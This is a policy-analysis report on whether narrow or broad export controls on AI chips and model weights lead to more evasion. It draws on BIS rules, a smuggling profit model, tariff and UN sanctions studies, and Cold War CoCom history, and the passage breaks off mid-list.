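# Do narrow export controls on AI chips and model weights produce less evasion than broad ones?

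## What makes an export control narrow or broad, and what counts as evasion

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Governments use these laws to keep weapons, and civilian technology with military uses, away from rivals. The United States and its allies ran a joint embargo against the Soviet bloc for most of the Cold War. Since 2022, the United States has also controlled exports of the advanced chips that train and run AI models and, for a time, of model weights, the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it.

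An export control can be narrow, restricting only a few items or buyers, or broad, requiring licences for a long list of goods going to most of the world. Advocates of narrow controls say they give fewer people a reason to cheat. Critics say people can get around a narrow rule by using whatever it leaves out. Testing either claim requires care with the words "narrow" and "evasion", because each has several meanings.

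### How a control works

In the United States, most of this work is done by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the rules. BIS can issue subpoenas, run undercover investigations and make arrests, and it also hears appeals against its own licence denials, as Steinfeld notes in *Chips, China and Choke Points*.

An exporter first checks the product and its destination against the control list. Each entry on the list gives the technical parameters that bring a product under control and the destinations for which it needs a licence. The exporter then checks who the buyer is and what the buyer plans to do with the goods. A foreign owner who later ships the goods to another country, or transfers them to someone else in the same country, has the same duties.

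A licence requirement can be a formality or close to a ban, depending on how BIS reviews applications. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant can show why it should not. Under case-by-case review, it presumes neither. According to Steinfeld, BIS presumed denial for almost anything useful to the 5G work of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, while its October 2022 chip rules allowed case-by-case review for foreign-owned factories in China. A long control list can therefore stop very little if officials approve most applications. Gates (2010), in *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*, complained as defense secretary that officials were reviewing tens of thousands of applications for exports to European Union and NATO countries and approving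 well over 95 percent of them.

American controls also cover some goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, though the maker may not comply. Steinfeld counts eight versions of this rule, most of them written after 2018. BIS used one in August 2020 to cut Huawei off from foreign goods made with American technology. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) reports the agency's view that even the Ascend AI chips Huawei designs itself are likely subject to American rules, wherever they are made.

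The list entry for advanced AI chips, number 3A090, is mostly arithmetic. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), for which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry conventionally counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the chip's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 that puts a chip in the entry's top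 tier on TPP alone.

The same calculation converts regulatory limits into numbers of chips. A rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for certain data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, and dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 758. Computing power expressed as the number of H100s that would supply it is measured in "H100-equivalents".

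### Four respects in which a control can be narrow

An export control can be narrow or broad in the items, destinations, buyers and uses it covers. These dimensions vary independently, and much of the argument over whether American policy is "targeted" comes from people looking at different ones.

Entry 3A090 is narrow by item, since it covers only chips above set performance levels. Gates described the opposite extreme, a system that required separate licences for "every latch, wire and lug nut" of an F-16 fighter whose export the US government had already approved.

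Before November 2026, the chip licence requirement covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also applied anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the rules, or "restricted countries" in this report). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the requirement for the most powerful chips to every country. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

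The main control on buyers is the Entity List, on which BIS names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Such a list is narrow because it covers only the organisations it names. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports that BIS broadened the list in September 2025 to cover any firm at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change for a year that November.

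The November 2026 rule is an example of a control based on use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. In a country with no general licence requirement for chips, the exporter could send the same chips to the same data centre without a licence if the customers were local hospitals.

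| Control | Items | Destinations | Buyers | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licence before November 2026 | Narrow: advanced AI chips | Middling: about 40 countries | Broad: all buyers there, plus restricted-country firms anywhere | Broad: any |
| Worldwide licence of January 2025 | Narrow: most powerful AI chips | Broad: every country | Broad: all, with exceptions | Broad: any |
| Huawei controls from August 2020 | Broad: many goods made with US technology | Broad: followed the company abroad | Narrow: one company and its listed affiliates | Broad: any |
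| Data-centre rule of November 2026 | Narrow: advanced AI chips | Broad: every country | Narrow: data centres serving restricted-country firms | Narrow: large-scale remote computing |

None of the four is narrow all the way across. The data-centre rule comes closest, and it applies to the whole world.

### "Small yard, high fence"

The usual slogan for narrow controls is "small yard, high fence", but sources disagree about who coined it. Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, in *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, which Majalla reprinted, credit it to Gates. His 2010 speech expresses the idea in slightly different words: "higher walls are placed around fewer, more critical items". Arms Control Today's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* says the Obama administration's whole reform was commonly described as "higher fences around fewer items". *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational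 Knowledge Flows* (2025) instead names Sacks as the originator. The idea probably came from Gates and the word "yard" from later writers.

Gates's motive was practical, as he had tracked forbidden technology transfers for the CIA from 1982 and recalled wasting time on "technologies you could buy at Radio Shack". Laskai and Sacks wanted a similar approach to China that would protect only a few technologies, but protect them aggressively.

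The "small yard, high fence" slogan became official policy on 12 October 2022, days after BIS issued its first sweeping chip controls on China. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that think tanks and universities had been citing the concept for years and that the administration was now implementing it. He placed "chokepoints for foundational technologies" inside the yard. CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the approach as restricting a narrow set of advanced technologies with military applications while wider trade and investment with China continues.

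The intended size of the yard is less clear. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS told a conference on economic security that the original idea came from a policy of staying one to two generations ahead of China and trading fairly freely below that line. But by autumn 2022 Sullivan was saying that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", which CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) treats as a major break with earlier strategy. The new goal sets no natural limit on the controls, whereas a fixed lead lets the government release older technology as the frontier advances.

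Critics think the yard has grown accordingly. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that it now takes in whole supply chains. He adds that the 2022 rules set the threshold for "advanced" logic chips at 16/14 nanometres (a label for a generation of manufacturing technology) when leading factories had already reached 7 and 5. Sullivan still maintained in October 2024 that the yard was small, as Medill on the Hill reported in *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade* (2024). Steinfeld, a critic of the policy, agrees that the chip controls generally follow the old principle of covering as few technologies as possible. Part of this disagreement disappears when the controls are placed on the grid, because Steinfeld is judging them by the items they cover, as the slogan does, while much of Triolo's complaint concerns their reach. The foreign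 direct product rule extended the controls to Taiwan, and other provisions extended them to the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

### Five responses to a control

People who want to obtain or sell a restricted good can respond in at least five ways, only some of which are illegal.

Smuggling is the plainest. Someone moves the good to a forbidden destination without the licence, often with false papers or a concealed cargo.

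False classification means shipping a good openly but misstating what it is. A chip designer might tell a factory that a chip falls under the TPP limit when it does not. The 2025 text of entry 3A090 guards against this. A factory or packaging firm that wants to ship an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is controlled, and the buyer's word alone cannot rebut that presumption. The firm can rebut it with a datasheet from a designer whom BIS has approved or authorised or, if the packaging meets certain conditions, by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Honest confusion over classification can also help people who deliberately break the rules. Gates described an exporter whom officials caught deliberately shipping a controlled carbon composite, a material for missile nose cones, without a licence. The exporter escaped prosecution by producing two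 contradictory rulings from two government agencies.

Diversion occurs when a permitted buyer breaches the controls by sending the goods on. The original sale, for example to a firm in a third country, may be legal, and the seller may not know about the breach. The Vanguard USA reports that in November 2026 BIS imposed licence requirements on chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there.

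A lawful workaround achieves the same end by means the rule does not prohibit. Nvidia redesigned chips to stay within successive American limits. Chinese companies could also rent the computing power of chips that stay in a data centre abroad, a practice called remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity fell outside the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The limits of this permission were never entirely clear. In May 2025 BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a red flag for weapons-related uses, and the November 2026 rule withdrew much of the permission.

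Defection happens when an allied government declines to apply a shared control, or when a supplier outside the control sells in place of those inside it. Gates complained that some European satellite makers advertised their products as free of American export controls. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) found that members of the Western embargo differed widely in how hard they tried to stop leaks, and that Sweden and Switzerland, both advanced industrial economies, did not belong to it.

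Smuggling, false classification and diversion are evasion in the strict sense because someone breaks the rule to get a controlled item or put it to a controlled use. Lawful workarounds do not break the rule, and defection usually breaks no American law unless the goods fall under the foreign direct product rule. But all five may have the same effect for the government trying to deny the technology.

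### The measurement trap

A narrower control makes fewer acts illegal, so violations will tend to fall when a government narrows a control, even if the rival ends up with as much of the technology as before.

In a hypothetical example, a rival country would buy 100,000 H100s a year if there were no controls. A broad rule restricts both the H100 and a chip half as fast. Smugglers bring in 10,000 of each in 400 illegal shipments, so the rival gains the equivalent of 15,000 H100s. If the government narrows the rule to the H100 alone, smugglers bring in only 5,000 H100s in 100 illegal shipments, but the rival also buys 100,000 of the slower chips legally. It now gains the equivalent of 55,000 H100s. The narrower rule reduces violations by three quarters but more than triples the computing power the rival gains.

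Broadening a control can also increase recorded violations without changing anyone's behavior. When BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, an ordinary cloud contract could become a violation even if the same customers kept running the same computations. A rise in recorded violations after that date would be weak evidence that the broader rule had made anyone behave worse.

Three measures together avoid most of this problem. One is the number of violations. This is the most literal measure of evasion, but the count depends on what the law forbids and how hard officials look for breaches.

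Another measure is the quantity of the restricted good that reaches the rival, divided by the quantity the rival would have bought without the control. In the invented case, this share falls from 10 percent to 5 percent for H100s, so the narrow rule looks successful by this measure too. The measure's weakness is that nobody observes how much the rival would have bought without the control.

The last is the capability the rival gains by all routes, including smuggled goods, lawful substitutes, rented computing, purchases from competing suppliers, and whatever it learns to make at home because the control shut it out. It is the hardest of the three to estimate, but the only one that counts lawful workarounds and defection. The National Academies panel saw the need for this measure in 1982, when it warned against "equating the existence of controls with the lasting denial of technologies". The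 panel wrote that even perfectly effective American controls would close only one channel among many, and that tightening that channel could make third countries more attractive targets.

These measures can lead to different conclusions, and which one to use depends on what the control is for. If the aim is to keep one particular chip out of weapons laboratories, the share that arrives is close to the right measure, and the 100,000 slower chips may not matter much. If the aim is the largest possible lead in computing, as Sullivan wanted, those slower chips are most of what matters.

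## Why a narrower control might reduce evasion, and why it might not

Whether a narrower control reduces evasion depends on how potential smugglers, cargo inspectors, buyers in the restricted country and allied governments respond to it. Advocates of narrow controls make a prediction about each group, and some of these predictions could be right even if others are wrong.

### The case for narrow controls

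A narrow control should give fewer people a motive to cheat. If a rule covers ordinary laptops as well as supercomputers, every dealer who used to sell laptops to the forbidden country must either lose those customers or break the law, and some will break it. If the government takes laptops off the list, the dealers can sell them openly. Violations would then fall partly because selling laptops no longer counts as one. But supercomputer smuggling may also fall, because dealers who smuggle laptops learn which freight agents ask no questions, and the same agents can move a supercomputer.

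Officials can also examine each controlled shipment more closely when there are fewer of them, because a longer list does not necessarily bring more inspectors. Grunewald and Aird (2023) noted in *AI chip smuggling into China* that BIS's inflation-adjusted budget for its core work had barely grown since fiscal year 2018, even though the agency had taken on controls on AI chips and the tools for making them. The extra scrutiny is lost if a government shortens its list and then cuts enforcement staff.

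A narrower control might also reduce evasion by lowering the price buyers will pay for smuggled chips. A buyer pays a smuggler extra only for what the banned chip can do beyond the best legal one. If a legal chip does most of the same work, few customers will pay double for the banned one, and smugglers will have little to gain. Grunewald and Aird accordingly expected more chip smuggling when fewer chips were legally available in China.

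When the list of controlled items is short, allied firms give up fewer sales and have less reason to lobby for leaving the arrangement, so the rival finds fewer willing sellers outside it. This works less well if one ally makes most of the restricted item, because that ally then bears nearly the whole cost.

### The case against narrow controls

Governments put an item on a short list because a rival wants it badly and cannot easily make it or buy it elsewhere. People also pay smugglers the most for such items. A narrow control creates scarcity only in the few goods with the highest resale value, while a broad one creates it across thousands of goods, many of them ordinary and easy to replace.

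The smuggler's premium can grow even if the rule never changes. Grunewald and Aird pointed out that the American chip controls of October 2022 set fixed performance limits. As chips improved, the gap between the best chip China could buy legally and the best one on the world market would widen, increasing the incentive to smuggle.

This makes it hard for a government to use legal substitutes to shrink the smuggling premium while preserving the gap in capability. A substitute good enough to make smuggling unprofitable would probably also give the rival much of what the government meant to withhold.

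A rule that is narrow by item also sets its limit close to the most valuable goods. If a chip just above the limit needs a licence and a chip just below it does not, an exporter can gain by passing off the faster chip as the slower one, and a designer can gain by building a new chip that falls just under the limit. Broad rules have limits too, but the goods near them tend to matter less to the rival, so there is less to gain from getting around them.

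Rules that are narrow by buyer or destination can be evaded through intermediaries. A firm on a government's list can buy through a firm that is not on it, and a forbidden country can buy through a neighbour that needs no licence. The evader needs only one willing intermediary among all the buyers the rule doesn't cover. Requiring licences for sales to the whole region would make this harder, but it would also add paperwork to many legitimate sales.

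### A worked example

Illustrative numbers help to show how these arguments interact. A smuggler buys a restricted good for 100 and resells it in the forbidden market for 150, a premium of 50. If officials catch the shipment, the smuggler forfeits that gain and loses 300 in all, counting the seized good and the fine. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, the average profit on a shipment is:

(1 − *p*) × 50 − *p* × 300

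The expected profit falls to zero when *p* is 50/350, or 1 in 7 (about 14 percent). If *p* is higher, smuggling loses money on average.

Suppose officials can check 1,000 randomly chosen shipments a year and always recognise contraband. Under a narrow rule that covers 5,000 shipments, a smuggler has a 20 percent chance of getting caught, and smuggling is unprofitable. If a broad rule covers 50,000 instead, the chance falls to 2 percent and smuggling becomes very profitable.

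The example favours the narrow rule only because the premium has stayed at 50. If scarcity raises the premium to 200, the break-even chance becomes 200/500, or 40 percent, and smuggling pays even under the narrow rule. If a legal substitute cuts the premium to 20, the break-even chance drops to 20/320, or about 6 percent, and the narrow rule easily deters smuggling.

| Case | Controlled shipments | Chance of getting caught | Premium | Break-even chance | Average profit per shipment |
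|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rule | 50,000 | 2% | 50 | 14% | +43 |
| Narrow rule | 5,000 | 20% | 50 | 14% | −20 |
| Narrow rule, scarcer good | 5,000 | 20% | 200 | 40% | +100 |
| Narrow rule, close legal substitute | 5,000 | 20% | 20 | 6% | −44 |

By the same formula, smuggling is profitable under the narrow rule, with its 20 percent chance of getting caught, only when the premium is above 75. Under the broad rule, with a 2 percent chance, it is profitable at anything above about 6. Concentrating the checks therefore gives the narrow rule a large advantage, which it loses only if narrowing pushes the premium past 75. To deter smugglers at a premium of 200, the government would have to double its checks to 2,000 or raise the loss on capture from 300 to 800.

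Whether smuggling pays depends on the premium, the penalty and the chance of getting caught. The number of people with a motive to cheat is not part of that formula, but it affects how many people smuggle once smuggling pays.

False classification can undo the advantage of concentrated checks. After the government narrows the rule, 45,000 of the 50,000 shipments are unrestricted. A smuggler can label the restricted good as one of these, and officials who check only declared shipments of the restricted good will miss it. If they spread their 1,000 checks over all 50,000 shipments, the chance of catching any given false label falls back to 2 percent. Smuggling then pays even when a legal substitute has cut the premium to 20. A substitute that performs almost as well as the restricted good may also look much like it, which makes it easy to pass one off as the other.

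The example accounts for the risk of smuggling but leaves out a good deal else, including the expense. Grunewald and Aird estimated that in 2025 a network of shell companies placing small orders would get about 20 percent less computing per dollar than an ordinary buyer. A front company that ran a real cloud business and ordered chips in bulk would get only about 3 percent less. These were very uncertain guesses, with ranges of 0.4 to 96 percent for the shell companies and 0.2 to 41 percent for the front company, but they suggest that the smuggling method matters as much as the export rule.

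The example also keeps the premium constant no matter how many goods get through, but real smuggling eases the shortage and lowers the price. It assumes that inspectors choose at random, when they actually follow tips and trading records. And it assumes that everyone involved is after profit, but an army that needs a component may pay whatever the middleman asks.

The example also leaves out honest traders. Gordon (2025) argues that companies facing ambiguous sanctions rules and heavy enforcement protect themselves by refusing business that the law allows. A vague rule may therefore deny a rival more than its text requires, while lawful traders lose more business than anyone intended. The example covers only whether smuggling is profitable, so it also leaves out how much the rival gains from legal substitutes.

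### Relabelling: evidence from tariffs

Evidence on how much false classification happens is easier to find for import taxes than for export controls. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2004) compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. If both records were accurate, the two figures would match. Fisman and Wei called the difference between their logarithms the "evasion gap" and compared it with China's tariff plus value-added tax on each of 1,663 products in 1998.

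The gap was about 3 percent larger for every extra percentage point of tax. Among products with the same tax, Fisman and Wei found a wider gap when similar products were taxed less, which is consistent with importers passing off one good as another. They found no significant under-reporting of total quantities, so most of the evasion seems to have involved goods declared at customs under the wrong name or at a false price.

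A change in China's furniture taxes served as a small natural experiment. In 1996 the highest and lowest taxes within a narrow furniture category, such as seats and parts of seats, differed by an average of 20 percentage points, and the average gap was 64 percent higher for the items with the highest tax. In 1997 China made its furniture taxes uniform, and the difference in the gap shrank to about 3 percent.

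This supports the warning about close legal neighbours, but two other results support the case for narrow controls. Many Chinese imports were legally exempt from tariffs. For a product with complete exemption, Fisman and Wei estimated that a higher official tax had no effect on evasion, presumably because importers could lawfully avoid paying it. Evasion also responded little to tax at lower rates, rose markedly once the rate passed the median of 34 percent, and then levelled off. The worked example would produce a similar threshold if evaders faced a roughly fixed penalty, because evasion would be profitable only when the gain was large enough.

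The penalty for smuggling can rise with the gain. Fisman and Wei cite a 1974 model by the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki in which higher taxes reduce evasion, because the punishment grows with the amount of tax evaded. Similarly, if a smuggler's loss on capture were always six times the premium, the break-even chance of capture would stay at 1 in 7 no matter how scarce the good became. A government that narrows its controls to very valuable items could therefore offset some of the extra incentive to smuggle by tying fines to the resale price.

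The study's figures are noisy because Chinese customs sometimes recorded goods that were only passing through Hong Kong as Hong Kong exports. Fisman and Wei argue that this should not bias the result, since the same tax applied to both kinds of goods. They also found similar effects in changes between 1997 and 1998, when China's taxes on these products fell by an average of 5.6 points.

The incentive to relabel goods also applies under export controls, and it may be stronger, because the seller could otherwise lose the whole sale, while the importer of a taxed chair only saves some money. But the 3 percent figure has no direct equivalent for a licence requirement. Advanced chips may also be harder to disguise than furniture, because an expert can test what a chip does. Fisman and Wei's method would be difficult to reuse. They could treat Hong Kong's export records as roughly true because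 importers saved tax by lying to Chinese customs. Someone evading an export control has to deceive the exporting government, and may file the same false description with both governments.

### Intermediaries: evidence from UN sanctions

The closest large body of evidence on controls for particular buyers and destinations concerns UN Security Council sanctions. Since the mid-1990s almost all of these have been "targeted", meaning they restrict particular people, organisations, goods or regions and leave the rest of a country's trade alone. The Council moved away from total embargoes mainly because of the suffering that the embargo on Iraq caused, rather than because of evasion.

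The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho, 2012) divides the history of UN sanctions into 56 episodes, each with its own mix of measures and aims, and scores how well each one worked. Sanctions that aimed to constrain a target, by limiting its access to money, arms or sensitive goods, succeeded in 42 percent of episodes, while those that aimed to change its conduct succeeded in 13 percent. The 42 percent figure is more relevant here, because most export controls also try to limit what a rival can get. It may be too high, though, since the overall success rate fell from 31 percent in this early analysis to 22 percent in Biersteker's *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (2015), after the database had grown to 63 episodes.

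Targets evaded even sanctions that worked fairly well, by sending trade through third countries, setting up front companies, disguising ships and stockpiling supplies. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium found that diversion through third countries was a common form of evasion in episodes that succeeded in constraining the target. Smuggling is therefore poor evidence that a control has failed, since the target may be getting much less than it would otherwise have bought, and at a higher price.

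The consortium also found that results varied with the kind of narrowness. Successful efforts to constrain tended to single out a government's leaders, a particular rebel faction or their main supporters, while unsuccessful ones more often named every party to a conflict. Precision about buyers therefore seems to have helped. But measures restricted to one region of a country tended to fail, while those covering the whole country did better. Covering more items also went with success, as arms embargoes worked better alongside bans on oil, diamonds or timber, or limits on finance. Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert (2016), in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book on UN sanctions, judged that arms embargoes were generally ineffective at constraining violence when the Council used them alone.

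These are correlations in a small sample, as the consortium warned, and the scores measure whether sanctions worked, not how much people evaded them. There is also no good comparison group of recent broad UN sanctions. Biersteker reported that corruption and crime increased in 69 percent of the 63 episodes and remarked that prohibitions create powerful incentives for evasion. That figure is not an evasion rate, however, and on its own it does not show whether total embargoes would have produced more crime or less.

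38 North's *Loopholes in UN Sanctions against North Korea* (2014) describes a survey of documented violations involving 161 companies, people, ships and aircraft. A large majority of the companies and individuals were registered outside North Korea. Trading companies were especially hard to track because they own few fixed assets and can easily change their names, while ships and aircraft are easier to follow. Documented cases may overstate the role of foreigners if investigators find them easier to trace than North Koreans. Still, the pattern fits the objection that a list of forbidden buyers leaves their unlisted agents free to buy for them. It also suggests that officials can counter evasion by watching the ships and aircraft that carry the goods, without adding to the list of controlled goods.

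Evidence from UN sanctions applies only partly to export controls. Security Council sanctions bind every UN member, while an American control may have the support of only a few allies, so a target should find more lawful sellers outside the American rule. But only a few firms make the most advanced chips, whereas arms, timber and diamonds come from many places. This gives a government more power over the first sale of chips, though less over what happens afterwards.

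### Third countries and allies

When a control removes some sellers from a market, others can take their place. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early uses case studies and statistical analysis of American sanctions to examine who replaces them. He separates countries that help a target for political reasons, usually with aid, from countries whose firms trade with it for profit. The United Arab Emirates, a hub for goods bound for Iran, is his main example of the second group. American allies often profited this way too, and Early argues that a valuable ally can expect Washington to hesitate before punishing it.

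This favours export controls that are narrow by item, provided that the items have few makers. If Washington restricts an ordinary machine tool, a dozen other countries may be able to sell one instead, but if it restricts a chip that nobody else can make, third countries can only resell what they have bought. Resale can still be very profitable, so Early's findings are less reassuring about controls that are narrow by destination. A country that needs no licence to buy the chips and already trades heavily with the target is well placed to resell them there.

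However, his evidence mostly concerns national trade, and governments do not always direct the firms that evade controls. *Track and Disrupt*, a commentary on the sanctions against Russia from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that efforts to get third countries to comply will succeed only if governments understand and counter the private networks behind the trade. A government may agree to stop diversion and still lack the customs staff to do it.

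Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) is the standard study of when governments join sanctions led by another country. Martin analysed sanctions since the Second World War and added case studies, including Western limits on technology for the Soviet Union. She found more cooperation when the leading government accepted substantial costs and when an international institution called for the measures. Accepting costs made the leader's commitment believable to allies, who want some assurance that it will not quietly take the customers they give up.

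A short list of controlled items reduces what allies lose, which should help keep them in. But it may also reduce what the leading country visibly gives up, and by Martin's reasoning that makes its requests less persuasive. Allied disputes over the Soviet embargo were partly about who bore the losses, and the issue returned when Washington opened the way to sales in China of Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100. Allies are most likely to keep supporting a narrow control if the leading country's own firms bear a fair share of the lost sales.

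Martin's findings apply to export controls better than most sanctions research does, because her cases included technology embargoes. But she studied whether governments cooperated, and a government can join a control without enforcing it well.

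## The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. CoCom's embargo list more than tripled by the middle of the Korean War, and by 1958 it had shrunk by more than half, so its history gives some idea of how allies and firms behave under longer and shorter lists.

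### An embargo without a treaty

CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and later added Japan and nearly all of NATO. The founders probably never put their agreement in writing, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a chapter of a study for the US Congress. Members had no legal duty to follow the committee's decisions.

The delegates, who met in Paris, kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear goods and one for "dual-use" goods, which were civilian products with military potential, such as computers and jet engines. They rarely argued about the first two lists. They divided the dual-use list into items that members embargoed outright, items they allowed in limited quantities, and items that firms could sell if the exporting government monitored how the buyer used them.

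A government whose firm wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for an exception, which any other member could veto. From 1974 to 1977, members considered 5,322 requests and refused only 101, or less than 2 percent. None of the refused requests was American, though the United States made about two-fifths of all requests. The United States was also the strictest in reviewing other members' requests, and objected to 30 of the 31 that failed in 1977.

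CoCom had no power to punish violations, so a firm that broke its rules faced only its own country's law, and the risk depended on where the firm was based. A government could override a refusal by invoking its national interest. A State Department official could recall only about a dozen such cases in 30 years, which suggests that open defection was rare, but governments usually kept sales that might draw objections away from the committee. American businessmen often complained about a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland that American rules would have prevented.

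### Longer and shorter lists

Members kept the embargo list secret, so Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated its length from published national lists and private interviews. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced their figures, some of which appear here.

| Date | Items embargoed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | Members agree on CoCom's framework |
| January 1952 | 285 | Korean War |
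| March 1954 | 265 | Eight months after the Korean armistice |
| August 1954 | 170 | After the 1954 cuts |
| March 1958 | 181 | Before the 1958 cuts |
| July 1958 | 118 | After the 1958 cuts |
| August 1965 | 161 | |
| September 1972 | 151 | Détente, the easing of East-West tension |
| March 1976 | 149 | Détente |

These numbers are a rough guide to breadth, because one entry might cover a single machine and another a whole class of them.

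The early list was long partly because the allies depended on American money. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but Washington never carried out the threat. When an ally wanted to make such a sale, American officials could agree to a CoCom exception and then cite it as a reason to continue the aid.

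By 1955 aid had fallen to about $2 billion and the trade had grown to nearly $2.5 billion, so the allies had more to gain from selling and less to lose by annoying Washington. CoCom cut the list by about a third in 1954 and by another third in 1958, the second time after five months of arguing, according to Time's *TRADE*. Foreign businessmen complained that the embargo had not noticeably slowed Soviet industry and was making China more dependent on Moscow.

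China had been under a stricter embargo than the Soviet Union since the Korean War, a gap known as the "China differential". In 1957 Britain announced that it would stop applying the extra restrictions. Other allies followed, and CoCom then used the same list for both countries, while the United States kept its own embargo on China. The differential could be evaded because the Soviet Union could buy goods barred only to China and pass them on. West German officials opposed special treatment for Romania in 1979 for a similar reason, since technology sold there might end up in the Soviet Union.

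Nobody has a count of violations that would show whether firms cheated less after these cuts, and the count would probably have fallen anyway because fewer sales were forbidden. A better sign is that CoCom survived after the United States could no longer buy cooperation. Officials interviewed in Bonn and Paris for the 1979 study complained about American delays and inconsistency but still thought the committee useful. They disagreed with Washington about dual-use goods, but none questioned the embargo on weapons. This supports the argument that allies will more readily keep to a list if they agree that the items on it should be controlled.

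### The pipeline dispute

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, CoCom members agreed to stop seeking exceptions for sales to it. The next dispute was over controls the United States imposed outside CoCom. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a gas pipeline to Western Europe. In 1982 the administration extended the restrictions to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American parts or technology.

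Allied governments refused to support the sanctions. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, by Wallerstein and Snyder, describes how Britain and France used "blocking statutes" to forbid companies on their territory to comply. Reagan lifted the sanctions that November, but Wallerstein and Snyder argue that the quarrel hurt cooperation for years. No other CoCom country later agreed to carry out intrusive checks on how foreign buyers used dual-use goods, or to require permission for their re-export. Allies also became suspicious of American motives in disputes that really were about Soviet weapons.

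The pipeline ban was narrow by item and destination, covering one industry's equipment and one country. The allies objected that the United States was giving orders to companies on their soil to advance a foreign policy they had not agreed to, and was disrupting contracts their firms had already signed. A shorter list of banned items would not have prevented their revolt. A control that is narrow by item can still alienate allies if the government imposing it claims broad authority over foreign firms.

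### Two American arguments for a shorter list

By then the Pentagon had received a detailed proposal for narrowing the controls. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, led a task force that wrote the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report. The task force argued that the government should worry less about products and more about the knowledge needed to design and make them. A country that learns to make computers can keep producing and improving them, so it gains more than it would by buying one.

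The task force based this on studies by four panels of industry and government experts, covering airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and semiconductors. Each panel rated 17 ways technology moves abroad, and their rankings were very similar. Complete "turnkey" factories, licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures ranked highest. Trade exhibits and product sales without operating and maintenance data ranked near the bottom. The panels thought that engineers could rarely work out current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart.

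The task force also thought that officials' attention was spread too thin. The export office received more than 200 applications a day, only about a tenth of them for sales to communist countries. Officials gave routine product sales the same emphasis as deals that would teach someone how to build a jet engine. Bucy's group wanted to "shorten drastically" the CoCom list so that officials could concentrate on know-how and on "keystone" equipment, meaning the special machine that completes a production line otherwise made up of ordinary tools. The group accepted that a shorter list would let some undesirable technology through.

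Many of the experts worked for companies that stood to gain from freer product sales, including Boeing, General Electric and Intel. But they also recommended tighter limits on the factories and licences that such companies sold, so self-interest does not fully explain their advice. A larger weakness is that they offered informed opinion about how technology spreads and did not measure evasion. Know-how may also be harder to police than machinery. The task force worried that the government might never discover what American consultants were doing in communist countries.

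Congress endorsed the approach in 1979, and the Defense Department compiled a Militarily Critical Technologies List. The list became so long that a panel later convened by the US National Academies could see no priorities in it. The panel judged Bucy's criteria sound in theory but not always useful in practice.

The panel published its own findings as the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* in 1987 and had much better data. Its consultants examined 1,618 licence applications from Commerce Department files. They found that:

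- 90 percent of individual applications were for exports to non-communist countries;
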